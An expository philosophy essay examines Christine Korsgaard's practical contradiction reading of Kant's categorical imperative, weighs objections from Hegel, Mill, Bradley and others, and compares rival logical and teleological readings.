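# The practical contradiction reading of Kant's categorical imperative, and whether it can be made a decision procedure

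## Kant's test and what a contradiction is supposed to show

The categorical imperative is the principle that the Prussian philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) considered the foundation of all moral duty. He stated it in several versions in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). The first and best known, the Formula of Universal Law, requires a person to test the principle behind an intended action by asking whether he could will that everyone act on it. Kant held that if the principle is wrong, trying to will this ends in a contradiction. Philosophers still disagree about what sort of contradiction he had in mind. In *Kant's Formula of Universal Law* (1985), the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard defended the practical contradiction reading, on which the wrongdoer's action would no longer achieve his purpose if everyone adopted his principle.

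For Kant, an imperative is a command of reason. Most imperatives are hypothetical, meaning they bind a person only if he wills some end. For example, anyone who wants to bisect a line by a reliable method must draw two arcs from its endpoints, but nobody has to want to bisect it. A categorical imperative binds people whatever their ends. Kant thought there could be only one fundamental principle of this kind, and that every particular duty depends on it.

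### Maxims and the formula

The formula tests a maxim, the principle on which a person acts. Kant calls a maxim "subjective" because it reflects that person's perspective, including their ignorance and inclinations, whereas a practical law holds for every rational being. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, Robert Johnson and Adam Cureton give a maxim three parts: an act, the circumstances in which the person will do it, and the purpose it is meant to achieve. For example, a borrower's maxim might be "When I am short of money, I will promise a repayment that I know I will never make, in order to get a loan."

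The purpose matters because the same behaviour can come from different maxims. Kant describes a merchant who charges a child the same price as any other customer. The merchant may do this because honesty requires it or because a reputation for fixed prices is good for trade, and an onlooker could not tell which. Kleingeld (2017) points out in *Contradiction and Kant's Formula of Universal Law* that the formula applies to the merchant's maxim, and only indirectly to his action.

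Kant says that one should act only on a maxim that one can "at the same time" will as a universal law. He then offers a second version, on which one should act as if one's maxim were about to become a law of nature. By "nature" he means the existence of things so far as universal laws govern it. The second version is easier to picture. If a borrower's maxim is to make false promises when he is short of money, its universalised world is one in which everyone short of money makes false promises to get it, as regularly as stones fall. The borrower also has to place himself inside that world. Korsgaard quotes a later passage in which Kant has the agent ask about a system of nature "of which you yourself were a part".

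What a person "can will" must mean what he can will without contradiction. Korsgaard's reason is that, for Kant, the will is practical reason, and everyone must reach the same conclusions about duty. So what someone can will cannot depend on his temperament, though a misanthrope might say that he can will almost anything.

Johnson and Cureton break the test into four steps, following an outline they credit to Onora O'Neill, John Rawls and others. The agent first states the maxim, then recasts it as a law of nature on which everyone in the relevant circumstances acts. Next, the agent asks whether a world with that law is conceivable with the maxim in it. If it is, the agent asks whether one could rationally will to act on the maxim there.

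### The four examples

Kant applies the formula to four people, whom he chose to cover every combination of perfect or imperfect duty with duty to oneself or to others. Their maxims break down roughly as follows.

| Case | Circumstances | Action | Purpose | Duty at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | Longer life threatens more misery than pleasure | End one's life | Escape from the misery, out of self-love | Perfect, to oneself |
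| False promise | One believes oneself short of money | Borrow, with a promise one knows one will not keep | The money | Perfect, to others |
| Neglected talents | One is comfortable and has a useful gift | Leave the gift undeveloped | Enjoyment | Imperfect, to oneself |
| Refusing help | One is doing well while others struggle | Give no help | Kant names none | Imperfect, to others |

Kant explicitly states a maxim only for the first two cases, and his maxim for the false promise omits the purpose, so the reader has to supply it. He gives the man who refuses to help others a short speech ("What has it to do with me?") but no maxim. Kleingeld (2023), in *A Defense and Development of the Volitional Self-Contradiction Interpretation*, notes that interpreters can therefore give this man a short maxim, never to help, or a longer one that adds his wish for help when he needs it himself. The choice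 affects where a contradiction appears.

The first man is weary of life after a run of misfortunes, but still in possession of his reason. Kant objects to his maxim of suicide from self-love because the function of self-love is to further life. A nature in which that same feeling led people to destroy life would contradict itself, and so could not last as a nature.

If everyone who believed himself in need borrowed money on a false promise to repay it, Kant says, nobody would believe such promises, and lenders would laugh at them as empty pretence. Such a universal law would make both "the promise and the end one might have in making it" impossible.

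In the two remaining cases, Kant concedes that the imagined world could exist. People could neglect their talents and live for amusement, as he supposed the South Sea Islanders did. But he argues that a rational being necessarily wills the development of all his faculties, since they serve all sorts of possible purposes. The human race could also survive without mutual aid, and might even do better than in a world where people talk warmly of benevolence and cheat when they can. Still, the man who refuses to help others cannot will such a world, because he may sometimes need their love and sympathy, and by his own law he would have left himself no hope of them.

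### Two ways to fail

Most of the later argument depends on the passage that follows the examples, at page 424 of volume 4 of the standard Academy edition. Kant writes there that some maxims "cannot even be thought without contradiction as a universal law of nature". Others can be thought as such a law, but nobody can will that they become one, "because such a will would contradict itself". Commentators call the first failure a contradiction in conception, which Kant illustrates with suicide and the false promise, and the second a contradiction in the will, which he illustrates with neglecting one's talents and refusing to help others.

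For Kant, a maxim that nobody can think as a universal law violates a strict or narrow duty, and one that nobody can will as a universal law violates a wide or "meritorious" duty. These are the perfect and imperfect duties in the grid. Kant says in a footnote that a perfect duty allows no exception for the sake of inclination. Johnson and Cureton, following Thomas Hill, say that a perfect duty requires never (or always) doing something in the relevant circumstances, while an imperfect duty requires doing it sometimes and to some extent. So nobody may make the lying promise even once, but a person who helps some people on some occasions may be doing all that the duty of aid requires.

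A reading of the formula therefore has to condemn the right maxims and show each one failing at the right stage of the test, because the stage at which a maxim fails determines how strict the duty is.

The match is neat only in the *Groundwork*, where Kant warns that he has arranged the duties for convenience and will classify them properly later. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he divided them into duties of justice and duties of virtue, and Korsgaard shows that this division does not coincide with the older one. For instance, the duty not to kill oneself is perfect, but Kant places it among the duties of virtue, which he describes as wide.

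Interpreters also disagree about whether Kant describes two tests or one, though most speak of two. Kleingeld thinks there is one test that a maxim can fail at two stages. She compares it to a driving test, which a learner who cannot start the engine fails even though there is no separate test for starting the engine. On her view, a maxim that nobody can conceive as a law fails for the same underlying reason as any other bad maxim: one cannot will to act on it and at the same time will it as a law.

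### What a contradiction would prove

Universalising a wrongdoer's maxim can produce a contradiction even if the wrongdoer is not being incoherent. A man who lies to get loans can be perfectly coherent, and he may do well out of it. Korsgaard stresses that Kant does not call immoral conduct contradictory. If it were, the moral law would be analytic, or true by the meanings of the words, and Kant insists that it is synthetic. She takes the formula to test whether a person's reason for acting is sufficient, which requires that the person be able to let everyone else in the same position act for that reason.

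Kant says that when people do wrong, they want the opposite of their maxim to remain a law for everybody but make an exception for themselves, often "only for this once". Judged by reason alone, such a will would contradict itself. But since the wrongdoer looks at his act partly through his inclinations, "there is actually no contradiction here", only inclination resisting what reason commands. Kant's full argument that this resistance is irrational comes in the third section of the *Groundwork*. Korsgaard holds that any account of the test must fit that argument and must not build moral content into its idea of a rational will, since Kant still has to establish the connection between reason and morality.

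Allen Wood argues, in a note to his translation of Kant, that the formula of universal law can disqualify particular maxims but cannot produce positive duties such as keeping promises. He allows one exception, beneficence, because everyone wills his own happiness and with it the help of others. By Wood's count, *The Metaphysics of Morals* contains fifteen other ethical duties, and Kant derives all of them from a different version of the categorical imperative, which forbids treating people merely as means. If Wood is right, the failure of the borrower's maxim shows that nobody may act on it, but a general duty to keep one's word needs a further argument.

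### Neither the Golden Rule nor a count of results

In a footnote, Kant rejected the comparison readers often make between his formula and the Golden Rule, which tells people to treat others as they would like to be treated. He called the negative form of the rule trivial. It contains no duties to oneself. It also doesn't ground a duty to help others, since many people would happily go without help if that excused them from giving any. And a criminal could use it to argue against the judge who punishes him, since the judge would hardly want to be punished either. All three problems arise because the rule depends on what a person would like or put up with.

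Kant's test also differs from prudence. Kant grants that a lying promise may harm the liar more than it helps him, once people stop trusting him. But a person who keeps his word out of that worry would have no reason to keep it if he stopped expecting the harm. The problems in the universalised world do not threaten the liar in this one, because his lie will not cause everyone else to lie.

The suspicion that Kant is counting good and bad results after all, on a larger scale, is harder to dismiss. Ramsauer (2023) recounts in *Kant's Derivation of Imperatives of Duty* that Gottlob August Tittel objected as early as 1786 that the formula can only mean that we should act in the way we think would be beneficial if everyone did the same. The utilitarian John Stuart Mill later made much the same charge, writing that Kant fails "almost grotesquely" to find any contradiction in the universal adoption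 of immoral rules and shows only that nobody would choose the consequences. Korsgaard replies that this leaves Kant's word "contradiction" without a meaning. One could restore a meaning by defining a rational being as one who opposes bad consequences, but that definition would assume the link between reason and morality that Kant set out to prove.

Her reply seems right as far as it goes, though Tittel and Mill had a point. Kant's verdict does rest on a claim about how people behave, namely that lenders would stop believing borrowers if everyone lied to get loans. But he does not use that claim as a utilitarian would, to add up the harm to lenders and borrowers. The maxim would fail even if a world without credit turned out to be happier.

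### Which contradiction, and what "operational" means

Kant never says what kind of contradiction he means. In the phrases Kleingeld collects, a bad maxim must "necessarily contradict itself", or is "in conflict with itself", or involves a contradiction "in our own will". Kant's remark about the false promise supports two readings, because he says that both the promise and the purpose of making it become impossible. Some readers start from the impossible promise and look for something close to a logical contradiction, while Korsgaard starts from the defeated purpose. Others find the contradiction in a purposive order of nature, as the suicide example suggests. Still others, including Kleingeld, find it between willing the maxim for oneself and willing it for everyone. Korsgaard concedes that Kant's texts contain language for each of the three readings she compares, and that he may not have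 noticed the differences among them. The false promise fails on most of these accounts, but whether some other maxims fail depends on which account is used.

It also determines what anyone could hope to make operational, which can mean three different things. The most modest aim is a criterion, a clear statement of what makes wrong actions wrong. Another is a method, a way for a thoughtful person to find out which actions those are. Mark Timmons, in *Decision Procedures, Moral Criteria, and the Problem of Relevant Descriptions*, explains that one principle need not supply both. A utilitarian may believe that right actions are those that produce the most happiness, and also have good evidence that people produce more of it by minding their own business than by trying to calculate it. His criterion is then general happiness, and his method is looking after himself. Timmons adds that a method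 has to be reliable and within ordinary human powers.

The most demanding goal is to turn the test into an algorithm that takes a described maxim and returns a verdict in finitely many steps, without moral judgement. Any two people, or a computer, would then get the same verdict from the same description. Timmons uses "decision procedure" for any usable method, but in the strict sense the phrase applies only to such an algorithm.

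Kant clearly thought he had a criterion, and he often writes as if he were offering a method. To find out whether a lying promise is right, he says, he asks himself whether he would be content for his maxim to hold as a universal law. He thinks ordinary people can do this without learning or worldly experience, because common reason has the principle as a "compass". But he does not seem to offer an algorithm, since he says in the preface that moral laws call for "a power of judgment sharpened through experience", partly to tell in which cases they apply.

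Ramsauer doubts that the four examples offer a method at all. None of the four people is puzzled about what to do; each is tempted to talk himself out of something he already knows. On his reading, Kant wanted to show that the kinds of duty his contemporaries already recognised share a single form. When Tittel complained that the formula was useless in practice, Kant replied by asking who would want to invent a new principle of morality, as if the world had been ignorant of duty until then. He gave no worked case in the formula's defence. Yet in the same footnote he compared his formula to a mathematician's, which fixes precisely what to do in order to solve a problem. Ramsauer answers that the problem may be self-deception, or a theoretical one, and need not be how to find out one's duty. That is possible, but it fits awkwardly with the earlier passage in which Kant puts the question to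 himself to learn whether he may lie.

The dispute is about what Kant was doing in 1785, so it doesn't rule out someone else turning his formula into an algorithm. That person would first have to specify which kind of contradiction the algorithm should look for, because Kant left that open.

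## The practical contradiction reading and the case for it

On the practical contradiction reading, the borrower wills to get a loan by making a false promise and also wills a world in which such promises get nobody a loan.

Korsgaard gave this reading its fullest defence, but she credits two earlier books with versions of it. Marcus Singer's *Generalization in Ethics* (1961) bases moral judgements on a generalisation principle, which says that what is right or wrong for one person must be right or wrong for anyone similar in similar circumstances. In *Acting on Principle* (1975), O'Neill set out to show that Kant's principle can guide action, against the old charge that it is an empty formalism. Her version tests whether a person could still act on a maxim in a world where everyone acted on it.

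Singer treated self-defeat as a contradiction in a weaker sense than the one that applies to beliefs. O'Neill thought self-defeat a less clear idea than contradiction, and supposed that this was why Kant brought in laws of nature. Korsgaard disagrees with both, arguing that a person who wills the defeat of his own purpose contradicts himself as strictly as a person who believes two incompatible things.

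### The steps of the test

For contradictions in conception, the test has three steps.

1. State the maxim, including its purpose.
2. Imagine that the action is the standard procedure for that purpose, so that everyone who has the purpose, in the circumstances, uses it.
3. Ask whether the action would still achieve the purpose for you in that world. If your purpose would be thwarted, the maxim fails.

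*Is the Categorical Imperative Self-Refuting?* describes a similar procedure, which it attributes to the "New Kantians", and explains what each part of the maxim is for. The circumstances and the action make up the rule that everyone follows in the imagined world. The purpose determines what would count as frustrating the plan.

The borrower's maxim is to make a false promise of repayment, when short of money, in order to get a loan. In the universalised world, people short of money try to get it this way, and lenders know it. A promise gets someone a loan only if the lender believes it, and lenders believe such promises only if they are normally true. So the lender turns the borrower away. Korsgaard adds that people in that world might still lend, but they would have found some other way to make sure of repayment, so the borrower's promise would still be useless to him.

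Korsgaard's phrase "standard procedure" matters because many wrong actions work as long as only a minority of people perform them. The test picks out actions that work only because they are exceptional. Her other example is cheating on an entrance examination. If every applicant cheated, the examination would let in many incompetent people, the school would replace it with another method of selection, and cheating would no longer get anyone in. Cheating could never have been the first or normal way of getting into a school, because it depends on most people using another way.

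The practical contradiction reading seems to capture what is wrong with cheating. The liar's promise works because other people keep theirs, so he is using their honesty to get money. Korsgaard sees this as one way in which a person who violates the Formula of Universal Law also treats others merely as means.

The purpose that fails has to be the one in the maxim. If the test counted any purpose the agent had, whoever applied it would need to find out what else the agent wanted, and two people with the same maxim could get different verdicts because one had an extra wish. Korsgaard wants to avoid both results. She also says the test works most smoothly when the action is purely a means to the purpose, and less smoothly for a maxim such as becoming a doctor to earn a living.

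### Why self-defeat is a contradiction

Korsgaard's main argument starts from hypothetical imperatives, which Kant calls analytic. A statement is analytic when the idea of its subject already contains the idea of its predicate, so that anyone who denies it contradicts himself. Kant claims that anyone who wills an end also wills the indispensable means within his power, so far as reason governs what he does.

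On Kant's account, willing an end contains willing the means because to will something is to regard oneself as its cause. Wishing is different, since a person can wish to speak Portuguese without doing anything about it. Someone who regards herself as the cause of an end also sees herself as using whatever causal connections lead to it, and those connections are the means. So a rational person who wills to speak Portuguese already wills to study it.

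Suppose someone wills an end, knows what it requires, has no reason against doing it, and still isn't moved to do it. Korsgaard says that this person acts as if she both did and didn't will the end. Korsgaard resists the objection that anyone who doesn't take the means must have had some reason not to, or must not really have willed the end. A depressed person may say she is too tired for it to be worth the trouble, but often her depression is better described as a cause of her irrationality than as a reason she has weighed. If nobody could fail in this way, the hypothetical imperative would not be a requirement that anyone could violate.

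The false promise involves the same kind of contradiction. The borrower builds his maxim from a hypothetical imperative, roughly that a person who wants ready cash ought to make a false promise, and he relies on its being true. But if he wills his maxim as a universal law, he wills a world in which that imperative is false, because false promises don't bring in cash there. Korsgaard considers this argument almost decisive. Kant explained hypothetical imperatives only a few pages before saying that bad maxims lead to contradictions, so it is reasonable to think he had the same sort of contradiction in mind.

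The argument gives Kant a meaning for "contradiction" that he needs anyway, and it doesn't depend on caring about other people. However, the two cases are not quite parallel. Kant's remark is about indispensable means, and a false promise is rarely the only way to get money. The borrower might still pawn his coat in the universalised world, so he isn't willing an end while refusing the only means to it. But he cannot consistently will to get the money by a false promise in a world where false promises get nobody any money. That is still a contradiction, since his maxim was to use that means for that end, but it goes a step beyond what Kant said about willing ends and means.

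Allen Wood raised a different difficulty in 1972, which Shawn Kaplan recounts in *A Critique of the Practical Contradiction Procedure for Testing Maxims* (2005). Wood thinks Kant gives two arguments against the false promise, one from the impossibility of the promise and one from the impossibility of its purpose. According to Wood, the second argument shows only that the borrower wills two contrary things. We can easily conceive of a person who does that, so it would be a contradiction in the will, but Kant needs a contradiction in conception. Kaplan allows that Korsgaard seems to escape this objection, because she finds the contradiction in the analytic link between end and means. But he thinks her test fails on other grounds, including the range of maxims it can handle and its internal consistency.

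Korsgaard can also say that the purpose belongs to the maxim, so a law that defeats the purpose conflicts with the maxim itself. I expect Wood to answer that this still doesn't make the law unthinkable. Kant says such maxims "cannot even be thought" as laws, and the practical reading fits those words less well than it fits his talk of a will that contradicts itself.

Korsgaard chose among the readings mainly on philosophical grounds, because she found language supporting each in Kant's texts. *Defending the traditional interpretations of Kant's Formula of a Law of Nature* questions that choice. Some textual support for every reading does not show that the evidence for each is equally strong, and if it were, one could leave open what Kant meant. This is a fair complaint about Korsgaard's interpretation of Kant, but it does not affect the practical reading as a test that people might use.

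### Rational willing and sufficient reasons

Korsgaard requires that the idea of a rational will not already contain morality, which rules out some easy ways of making the test work. If a rational will always sought a harmony of everyone's purposes, the false promise would fail at once, because it sets the borrower against the lender. But a person who doubts that reason requires him to care about the lender has no grounds for accepting this idea of a rational will. Korsgaard agrees that, for Kant, pure reason aims at a harmony of purposes, but she thinks that only morality tells us how to achieve it, so we cannot use that harmony as a starting point. Stapleford (2007) replies in *On the Contradiction in Conception Test of the Categorical Imperative* that she has misunderstood the role of natural purposes in Kant's argument.

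The practical reading meets her condition because it assumes only that a rational person takes the means to his ends. Even a thoroughly selfish borrower accepts this, since he is planning how to get the money.

Such a borrower may still wonder why he should care what would happen if everyone did the same, since everyone won't. Korsgaard answers by comparing reasons to causes. If one event is sufficient to cause another, the connection must hold universally. A person who thinks his purpose gives him a reason for an action likewise claims a connection between the two. If that connection would fail once everyone acted on it, she says, the purpose is not a sufficient reason for the action.

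The borrower has a reply to this comparison. Striking a match lights it only where there is oxygen, but we still say that striking it causes it to light. Similarly, he can say that false promises get people money wherever most borrowers are honest, and that this connection holds universally. To answer him, Korsgaard would have to say that he may not treat other people's honesty as a background condition, like oxygen. That seems right, because he is relying on something he refuses to provide himself. But this reason appeals to fairness, which her own condition prevents her from assuming at this stage. She accepts that the full defence has to wait for Kant's account of autonomy, the will's capacity to make its own law.

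### Purposes that belong to every will

The maxims of neglecting one's talents and refusing to help others pass the test for contradictions in conception. A man who neglects his talents wants leisure, and he could still have it if everyone else neglected their talents too. Korsgaard holds that universal adoption of these maxims would instead thwart an essential purpose, one that any rational will has, whatever its other purposes.

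Her two examples of essential purposes are the will's general effectiveness in pursuing its ends and its freedom to adopt and pursue new ones. A person who wills anything wants to be able to bring it about, and he cannot yet know everything he will later want to do. In a world where nobody develops any abilities, or nobody helps anybody, he would lack the means to do much of what he wants.

The argument about talents works better if it covers other people's talents as well as one's own. A man who neglects his own talents reduces what he can achieve whether or not anyone else does the same, so imagining a universal law adds nothing. But if nobody developed their talents, there would be no physicians to treat him and no builders to house him, and that depends on everyone acting as he does.

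Korsgaard sees it as an advantage of this reading that the same kind of contradiction appears at both stages. Universal adoption of the maxim thwarts a purpose, which comes from the maxim at the first stage and from the will itself at the second. The logical contradiction reading cannot treat both stages alike, because Kant says outright that maxims that fail only at the second stage can be thought as laws. Its defenders therefore need another kind of contradiction for those maxims.

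But she says that this is only a sketch. She calls the question of which purposes are essential, and how anyone could show that they are, "a topic in its own right", and does not pursue it. Kaplan grants that the second stage would be internally consistent if someone could fully justify general effectiveness as an essential purpose. He points out that a person's general ability to get what they want depends less on particular social conventions than the success of a particular lie does.

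Even with that justification, the argument for mutual aid would need more detail. A rich and healthy man might calculate that he will achieve more over his life if he never gives or receives help. If effectiveness means getting as much done as possible, the verdict on his maxim depends on his odds and may differ from the verdict on a poor man's. Korsgaard presumably means something closer to keeping the necessary means available, whatever the odds. If so, she has to show that freely given help is one of those means, and that a man with money could not simply hire it. In *Moral Health, Moral Prosperity, & Universalization in Kant's Ethics*, Wilson offers an alternative that makes agency central from the start. He asks whether a maxim could be a universal law consistent with "the integrity and effective exercise of rational agency", and claims that his account does better than Korsgaard's by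 her own criteria.

### Hegel's objection that the test is empty

The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel based his best-known objection to the formula on an example from Kant's *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788). A man is holding a deposit whose owner has died without leaving any record of it. His maxim is to increase his wealth by every safe means, and he wonders whether he may keep the money. Kant says that if this were a law, there would be no deposits. Hegel replied that a world without deposits, or without any property, contains no contradiction. It conflicts only with the assumption that property ought to exist, for which Kant has given no argument.

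Freyenhagen (2011), in *Empty, Useless, and Dangerous?*, finds three complaints in Hegel's *Philosophy of Right* (1821): nobody can derive particular duties from the bare idea of duty, the test cannot tell whether a proposed duty is a real one, and immoral actions can pass the test. The deposit example bears most directly on the second complaint.

Korsgaard answers that Kant doesn't need to assume that everyone wants deposits, because the man in the example wants them. He plans to get rich through a deposit, so he is relying on people to leave their money with others for safekeeping. He cannot also will a world in which nobody does. A defender of the logical reading can similarly reply that the man would be using a practice that doesn't exist. Korsgaard thinks her reply is better because it locates the conflict in what the man wants, and so shows why he is being unfair.

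This answers Hegel's objection as stated, because the man himself makes the assumption that Hegel thought Kant had added without argument. It doesn't show that there ought to be deposits, and Freyenhagen argues that judging a maxim separately from the institution it relies on can make the test give the wrong result. His example is the segregated buses of the American South, where the law kept Black passengers out of the front seats. If Rosa Parks had made it her maxim always to sit in front, he says, the maxim would have failed the test, because a bus doesn't have enough front seats for everyone.

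The example is a weak objection to Korsgaard. The limit on seats would apply equally to a white passenger with the same habit, and the maxim leaves out Parks's purpose. If she sat in front to oppose segregation, her purpose would have been better served had everyone who opposed it done the same.

A stronger example is an enslaved person who forges a travel pass to escape. If everyone who wanted to escape forged a pass, patrols would stop accepting passes, and the forgery would no longer work. This maxim fails for the same reason as the false promise, yet few people would call the forgery wrong. Korsgaard's *The Right to Lie* discusses the related question of lying to a murderer.

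The opposite problem arises with a saboteur who makes false promises to destroy people's trust in credit. If everyone with his purpose did the same, he would get what he wanted. His maxim therefore passes the test, even though he lies to the same lenders as Kant's borrower. The test shows whether the agent's plan depends on a practice, but not whether the practice deserves to survive. Hegel was right that the answer to this second question has to come from outside the test.

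### Mill's and Bradley's objections

For the false promise, the practical reading offers a good answer to Mill's charge that Kant only appeals to unwelcome consequences. The borrower may be happy to live in a world without credit, but his promise wouldn't get him the money there. That consequence counts against his maxim because getting the money is his purpose, and so he is committed to it.

Mill's charge has more force against the argument for mutual aid. That argument is easily put as the claim that nobody would choose to live in a world where people never help one another, which is just what Mill accuses Kant of saying. Korsgaard appeals to essential purposes in order to replace that preference with something every rational will is committed to. But until someone shows which purposes are essential, a follower of Mill can suspect that they are just things nearly everyone wants.

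The British philosopher F. H. Bradley objected in *Ethical Studies* (1876) that the test would condemn too much. If everyone obeyed the rule "Succour the poor", there would be no poor left to help. Bradley argued that this rule contradicts itself by the same reasoning that rules out theft because it destroys property. He said the same about loving one's enemies, since a person who loves his enemies tries to stop having any.

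Korsgaard replies that the purpose of helping the poor is to give them relief. A world without poverty satisfies that purpose in a better way, so nothing thwarts the giver's will. The reply is convincing, and it shows why the third step has to test whether the purpose would be thwarted. If it tested only whether the action could still work, charity would fail, because there would be no poor people left to help.

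The reply depends on the giver having the right purpose. If a man gives to the poor to win a reputation for generosity, the end of poverty would deprive him of this way to win it. His maxim would seem to fail, although his gifts do the poor as much good as anyone else's. Kant would deny that such gifts have moral worth, but an act can lack moral worth and still be permissible.

### Whether rational agency can justify the moral law

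All these replies concern what the test condemns, but they do not show why a person who sees that his maxim fails must give it up. In 1985 Korsgaard sketched an answer, arguing that an autonomous being must act on its own conception of a law and that a maxim that fails the test cannot be a law. She developed this argument in later work, and critics have questioned whether its premises are strong enough.

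*Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard's approach to ethics* examines two of her arguments. The argument from spontaneity begins with the claim that people have to choose as if they were free. Even someone who believes she has been programmed has to decide what to do. Choosing freely means acting on one's own principles, but we can ask why a person adopted a principle, and then why she adopted the principle behind it. Korsgaard ends the regress with the Formula of Universal Law, which she takes to require only that a free will choose some law. Nobody needs a further reason to adopt this formula, because it is already the principle of a free will.

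The critic objects that this proves too much. If everyone who chooses freely already follows the formula, nobody can violate it, and it cannot guide anyone's choices. Korsgaard concedes something close to this in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She says that a free will needs some law, but that the law might be to act on the desire of the moment, or to pursue what is best for oneself over a whole life. It is the moral law only if it covers every rational being. She therefore separates the categorical imperative, which even an egoist follows, from the moral law. She adds that her 1985 paper did not draw this distinction, and that its arguments show only that the moral law has content.

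To get from the egoist's law to the moral law, Korsgaard argues that reasons are public, so that one person's reasons have force for others as well. This could mean only that we can recognize that other people have reasons, or it could mean that their reasons also give us reasons to act. If two people want the last seat on a train, each can accept that the other has a reason to run for it, but it doesn't follow that either has a reason to let the other have it. The weaker claim is easy to accept but gives the egoist no reason to abandon egoism, and the stronger one comes close to assuming the conclusion.

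Korsgaard's other argument, the regress argument, is meant to support Kant's formula of humanity, which forbids treating people merely as means. People take their ends to be good, but things are good only because someone wants them, and satisfying a want is good only if it contributes to that person's happiness. Happiness is good only if the person has a good will. Korsgaard concludes that the power of rational choice is the source of all value, and so has value unconditionally. The critic replies that, even granting these steps, an end is good because it is chosen well, and the mere power to choose can also be used badly. The argument leaves open what choosing well consists in, so a religious believer could accept every step and hold that a good will is one that obeys God. Korsgaard's own example of someone who fails to act autonomously is Harriet Smith in Jane Austen's *Emma*, who lets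 Emma Woodhouse make up her mind for her. The critic concludes that neither argument shows that Harriet does anything wrong.

Others doubt the same step for different reasons. *Reciprocity Thesis in Kant and Hegel* examines the claim that anyone fully guided by his own reason is thereby subject to ethical requirements. It finds that Kant's argument for this claim fails, even as defended by Korsgaard and Henry Allison, and that Hegel offers some resources for a better one. In *The Normative Source of Kantian Hypothetical Imperatives*, Kong argues that Korsgaard makes Kant's division between analytic and synthetic imperatives incoherent by tracing hypothetical and categorical imperatives to a common source in self-legislating agency. If Kong is right, this is awkward for Korsgaard, whose main argument in 1985 relied on hypothetical imperatives being analytic and the moral law being synthetic.

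In *How We Can Be Free*, Korsgaard (2024) says that Kant never doubted that the categorical imperative is a principle of practical reason. He was puzzled by how it could be normative for us, because he wondered how pure practical reason could move us to act. A borrower could therefore follow every step of Korsgaard's test, agree that his lie works only because others are honest, and still ask why that should stop him.

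## Three rival accounts of the contradiction

Korsgaard's rivals have no quicker answer to that borrower than she does. They disagree with her about what goes wrong at an earlier step, when he tries to treat his maxim as a law for everyone.

### The logical reading

Kant says that the liar's maxim would "destroy itself" as soon as it became a universal law, and he speaks of an "inner impossibility" in maxims of this kind. Paul Dietrichson, Jonathan Kemp and Allen Wood (in his 1972 paper) took this language almost literally. Promising is a practice that exists only while people are willing to rely on each other's word. If everyone short of money promised falsely, and everyone knew it, a man who told a lender he would repay him would have spoken the words without promising anything. The imagined law therefore has everyone in need of money making false promises in a world where nobody can make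 a promise.

This argument does not depend on what the man wanted. It therefore fits Kant's statement of the maxim, which leaves out the purpose, and it uses "contradiction" in its usual sense. Defenders of the logical reading can also answer Bradley's objection about helping the poor. A law that everyone helps the poor people he meets can hold in a world without poverty, where it never applies. The borrower's case is different because people in his world still run short of money, and when they do, they cannot act as the law has them act.

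James Furner makes two textual objections to the practical reading, and Samuel Kahn answers both in *Defending the traditional interpretations of Kant's Formula of a Law of Nature*. First, Korsgaard wrote that the practice of promising would have died out in the universalised world, which takes time, whereas Kant says the maxim destroys itself at once. Kahn replies that she can remove the delay by stipulating that everyone knows the law, a stipulation Furner also needs. Second, Kant calls both the promise and its purpose impossible, while Korsgaard cares only about the purpose. Kahn answers that the purpose fails because the promise does. He adds that Kant's sentence is harder for the logical reading to explain, since the purpose is irrelevant on that reading and Kant had no reason to mention it. Kant's sentence seems about as awkward for one reading as for the other.

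The logical and practical readings give different verdicts on actions that stay possible but stop working when everyone does them. One of Furner's examples is the maxim of standing up at a lecture to get a better view. If everyone with a blocked view stood up, they could all still stand, so the maxim passes the logical test. But it fails the practical test, because many of them would see no better than before. Kahn points out that any maxim that fails the logical test also fails the practical one, because an action that nobody can perform gets nobody what he wants. Killing is the usual difficulty for the logical reading, since it doesn't depend on a practice that could disappear.

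Maxims like the egoist's are another difficulty, because Kant says that a world without mutual aid is thinkable. Mark Timmons tries to find a logical contradiction there too, using what he calls the logical/causal-law interpretation. Kleingeld explains that Timmons treats the universalised maxim as a law in a system of causal laws. If nobody could act on the maxim once it was such a law, anyone who willed the law would be willing a world in which people both act on the maxim and do not. For the egoist's maxim, the person applying the test also adds rational agents' commitments to the imagined world, including their commitment to getting help when they need it. A law that nobody ever helps is inconsistent with those commitments, so the idea of that world contains a contradiction.

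Kleingeld objects that Kant's examples contain no such step. It is also unclear whether the step produces a contradiction. People in that world would be committed to getting help and would not get it, but commitments often go unfulfilled without making a world impossible. To show that this world is impossible, Timmons seems to need the further premise that a law of nature cannot frustrate what rational beings are committed to, which comes close to saying that nature has purposes.

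Faviola Rivera-Castro defends another version of the logical reading. In a 2014 article, she objects that the practical reading models contradictions in conception on contradictions in the will. Korsgaard considered it a merit that both stages of the test involve a thwarted purpose. But a thwarted purpose is a problem for someone who wills, and Kant says that maxims that fail the first stage cannot even be thought as laws. On Rivera-Castro's own account, a maxim carries assumptions, and a contradiction arises when making the maxim a law makes one of them impossible. The borrower presumably assumes, for instance, that the lender will believe him. She also thinks that other interpreters misunderstand universality, because they picture everyone adopting the maxim, whereas a law of nature makes its effects necessary.

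Kahn replies that Kant never discusses propositions that a maxim presupposes, and that the traditional readers already treat the link between action and end in the universalised world as causal, and therefore necessary. He also says she misstates the practical test, which is whether the action would still get me what I want, not whether I can act on the maxim while everyone else adopts it. These corrections are fair, but her main charge still holds as a point about Kant's wording. Wood made the same complaint in 1972, and Korsgaard's best defence is still that the purpose is part of the maxim.

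### The teleological reading

On the teleological reading, a maxim fails if it could not be a law in a nature organised by purposes. The case for this reading rests on the suicide example, which is hard to explain on the other readings. If everyone who expected more misery than pleasure from life ended it out of self-love, each of them would escape the misery, and the plan is conceivable. Kleingeld concedes in a note that the example does not illustrate her own account well, because Kant says here that nature contradicts itself, whereas elsewhere he says that the maxim or the will does.

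H. J. Paton, the reading's best-known defender, could accept the passage as written. According to Paton, it is contradictory to suppose that self-love always serves self-preservation but sometimes leads people to stop living. The lying promise fails for a similar reason. If promises exist so that people can rely on one another, a nature organised by purposes could not include a law that made promises useless for that purpose. Paton's reading therefore explains both of Kant's contradictions in conception in the same way.

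Furner objects that the premise about self-love is about human beings. In some other possible nature, self-love might have a different function that suicide would not disturb. Kahn suggests that Paton could reply that Kant often defines instincts by their function. If self-love is by definition the instinct that promotes life, it has that function in any world where it exists.

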